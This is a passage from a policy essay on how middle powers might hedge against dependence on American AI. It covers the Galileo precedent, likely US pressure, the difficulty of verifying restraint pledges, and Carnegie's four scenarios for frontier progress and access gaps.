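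Galileo's business plan had assumed that it would start operating in 2008, but initial services began in December 2016. Private investors were supposed to pay most of the cost, but taxpayers paid nearly all of it, about €10 billion for the first set of satellites. Many phones now combine Galileo and GPS signals. When a fault took Galileo's services down for about a week in July 2019, receivers carried on with GPS. That is the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, although here the American system was the fallback for the European one.

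Galileo does well on the four signs of steadiness. The United States never cut Europe off and gave up trying to block the project, and the alliance survived. Europe kept to the terms on frequencies. Galileo became a rival to GPS, but the two systems work together. China completed its own global system, BeiDou, in 2020. It probably learned something as a partner in Galileo, but it had started BeiDou earlier, so Galileo did not cause it.

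The precedent is weaker for AI in two respects. Lewis observed that governments could build navigation satellites without American technology or support, which is why blocking them did not work, but AI hedgers need American chips. Galileo was still useful when it arrived eight years late because a position fix does the same job in any year, whereas a model eight years behind the frontier would be worth almost nothing.

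### How Washington could push back

Washington has much stronger means of stopping an AI hedger than it had against Galileo. Brookings expects a joint middle-power effort to provoke an American reaction. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of access to American cloud computing, or threaten tariffs under Section 232, a national security provision of American trade law. It could also use its alliances as leverage, as it did with South Korea in 1975.

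The nearest thing to evidence of such pressure is a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. According to Brookings, it was addressed to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft says that belonging to Pax Silica is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while also signing up to Pax Silica. But the letter does not name China, so officials could apply the same words to a coalition of allies. Nobody outside the government knows whether the State Department sent it.

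The Stanford memo predicts a subtler response. Washington might see an independent "third stack" of chips and models as a challenge to its security, and offer individual countries attractive deals to keep them from joining. These deals would be cheap and hard to call coercion. They would also exploit the trouble middle powers already have agreeing on who pays and who hosts the machines.

Some American officials may expect a coalition of middle powers to fall apart, which would give them little reason to stop or punish it. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, argued in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for acting together.

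Coercion is therefore most likely against a coalition that is getting close to a frontier model, or that plans to publish one. Washington would gain nothing by threatening a customer such as a health ministry with thirty chips and a copy of Mistral Medium. Brookings advises hedgers to say openly that they are strengthening supply chains, and also to stockpile advanced chips. The second piece of advice undermines the first, because a large reserve of idle chips looks much like preparation for a break.

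### The missing pledge and the missing inspectors

Japan has promised in a treaty not to build a nuclear weapon, inspectors check its plutonium, and Japan could plausibly break the promise. AI hedging has no equivalent of any of these. This matters because Fuhrmann's argument that latency protects a state depends on visible restraint, and Volpe's argument about bargaining depends on a promise the protector can believe.

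A pledge needs a limit that everyone can recognise, and no clear test separates a frontier model from an ordinary one. The American diffusion framework's threshold of 10^26 operations no longer looks like a candidate, because Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less. Any fixed limit would also allow more capable models as training methods improve. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year to stay equally strict.

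Inspectors would struggle too. A lump of plutonium is radioactive and exists in one place, whereas a large model's weights fit on a portable drive and can be copied while leaving the original intact. Inspectors could count a country's chips to learn how much it could compute, but not what it had computed. Existing checks, such as the reporting conditions on G42's chips, are mainly there to stop equipment and know-how from reaching China, and would not show whether the UAE was training a model of its own.

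Japan's nuclear restraint is a signal to other states because Japan could build nuclear weapons. The biggest difference with AI is that most middle powers stay below the frontier because they cannot reach it. Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The headline figure for Europe's gigafactories is €30 billion over several years, about 5 per cent of that. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) therefore advises middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments.

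A country gains no leverage by promising not to build something it couldn't build anyway. As in the bargaining calculation for South Korea, a concession is worth making only if it lowers the chance of something the protector fears. If that chance is 1 per cent with or without the concession, the hedger has nothing to bargain with. A coalition of a few countries might be in a different position. If it had raised several hundred billion dollars and ordered the chips, it could offer to stop, and Washington might offer something in return. But by then the coalition would also have given Washington its strongest reason to block the chips.

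### What visible restraint could mean

An AI hedger could still show restraint about things it can do, most usefully by keeping the weights of dangerous models private. A government could run a strong cyber-defence model for its own agencies and agree not to release its weights if tests showed that it could write the most serious kinds of exploit. That would address the American fear about open models near the frontier. It would also hurt companies such as Mistral, whose customers value models they can download, so the rule would need to be narrow.

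Joint testing could make such a promise believable. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together in July, which shows that two governments can measure the abilities of a model neither of them built. A hedger could submit its fallback model to the same tests before using it.

A hedger could also arrange its chips so that they are good for running models and poor for training them. Imagine a country that puts its reserve in separate sites of 500 H100s. Each site could hold about fourteen copies of Kimi K3, enough to serve a good many offices. A training run of 10^26 operations at one site would take:

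10^26 ÷ (500 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 16 years

Inspectors could check a building's size and power supply far more easily than what its chips were doing. However, the country could still fine-tune existing models, and it might later link the sites or move the chips. Under this arrangement, the country would give up the ability to train a replacement model, which is half of what AI latency is supposed to provide. A government would accept this only in exchange for something valuable.

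The obvious request is reliable access. The Stanford memo discusses an exchange in which the United States assures access to frontier AI and the other country makes safety and security commitments. It lists several problems: few governments currently trust American assurances, some have nothing that Washington wants, and many regard catastrophic AI risk as remote. The lack of trust is the most damaging problem, because it means that the United States would also have to show restraint.

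*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how a country can make such promises credible. It focuses on American promises to adversaries that fear a much more powerful United States, but the reasoning also applies to allies. A country can tie its hands, which means ensuring that breaking the promise would hurt it, or remove its own ability to break the promise. Patell and Guest point out that a promise made today may not hold once the balance of power has shifted, and that the next government may want different things.

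GPS is a good example of removing the ability. In 2007 the United States announced that its new satellites would lack the feature it had once used to degrade the civilian signal, so no later president could use those satellites to degrade it that way. The AI equivalent would be to let allies hold, on their own soil, encrypted copies of a frontier model that Washington could not delete. American companies would strongly object to the risk of theft, and the copies would become outdated.

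Tying the government's hands would be easier. Congress could require it to give notice before cutting off an ally's access, and to pay compensation if it doesn't. Foreign users of Fable 5 got no notice, whereas a member of the nonproliferation treaty must give ninety days' notice before leaving. Ninety days would be enough for an unprepared hospital to install a fallback, but it would also give a spy time to use a dangerous model. The law would therefore need an exception for emergencies, which officials would probably have invoked in June.

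### Carnegie's four worlds

Whether hedging steadies the order depends partly on how the technology develops. In their October 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy and colleagues build four scenarios from two variables: the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. They name the scenarios Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. The table applies the arguments about stability to each combination of the two variables.

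| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | A fallback calms little; a rival frontier project invites coercion | Tiers erode whatever hedgers do; safety limits are hardest to agree |
| Slow progress | Hedging is most likely to steady the order | Hedging is cheap and changes little |

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. The leading companies learn to prevent distillation and protect their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. It then has the motive and the means to restrict its best systems. A fallback would keep hospitals running but would not protect a country from attackers with far better models. Countries would be under the most pressure to attempt something like Leicht's joint project in this scenario, and Washington would have the strongest reasons to stop them. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that the best option for some countries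 is a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

If progress is slow and the gap stays large, the supplier has something valuable to offer for years, and the hedger's fallback doesn't go out of date quickly. Both sides have time to negotiate, as they did over Galileo. Trading restraint for access is most likely to work under these conditions, which are also the most like the nuclear order, where the technology for a first bomb has hardly changed. The danger is that a patient hedger might eventually catch up, but that possibility at least makes its promise to stop worth something.

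When progress is fast and the gap is small, anyone can download a model almost as good as the best one. Cutting off access then achieves little. The tiers lose their meaning because developers publish open models, and hedging contributes little to this. Washington might respond by tightening controls on chips, which would still be scarce. This is the worst case for agreeing on safety limits, because dangerous abilities would spread within months of appearing.

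If progress is slow and the gap is small, countries and suppliers have little reason for conflict. A cut-off would be an inconvenience, most countries could afford a good fallback, and the supplier would have no strong reason to object. Governments that had spent heavily on national models would probably regret it.

The small-gap worlds could still leave middle powers dependent. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) uses different variables: how interchangeable models are and how much capital it takes to make them. In its "Brent Crude AI" scenario, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only enormous companies can afford to produce them. A hedger there would be safest with spare chips and contracts in several countries, and a national model would add little.

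At the end of 2026, progress is fast and the size of the gap depends on the task. It is large for writing serious exploits and small for drafting a hospital letter. A health ministry and a cyber-defence agency in the same country can therefore face different scenarios, and the same hedge may satisfy the ministry while the agency looks for something more ambitious.

Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that controlling a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every scenario. Brookings warns against using such positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation hedgers want to avoid. IPPR thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone and should pool its strengths with other middle powers. South Korea's memory chips and the Netherlands' chipmaking machines give Washington a reason for caution even if neither government mentions them. An explicit threat to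 withhold them would draw more attention in the short run, but it would give American companies a reason to find other suppliers and make the threatening country's promises of restraint harder to believe.
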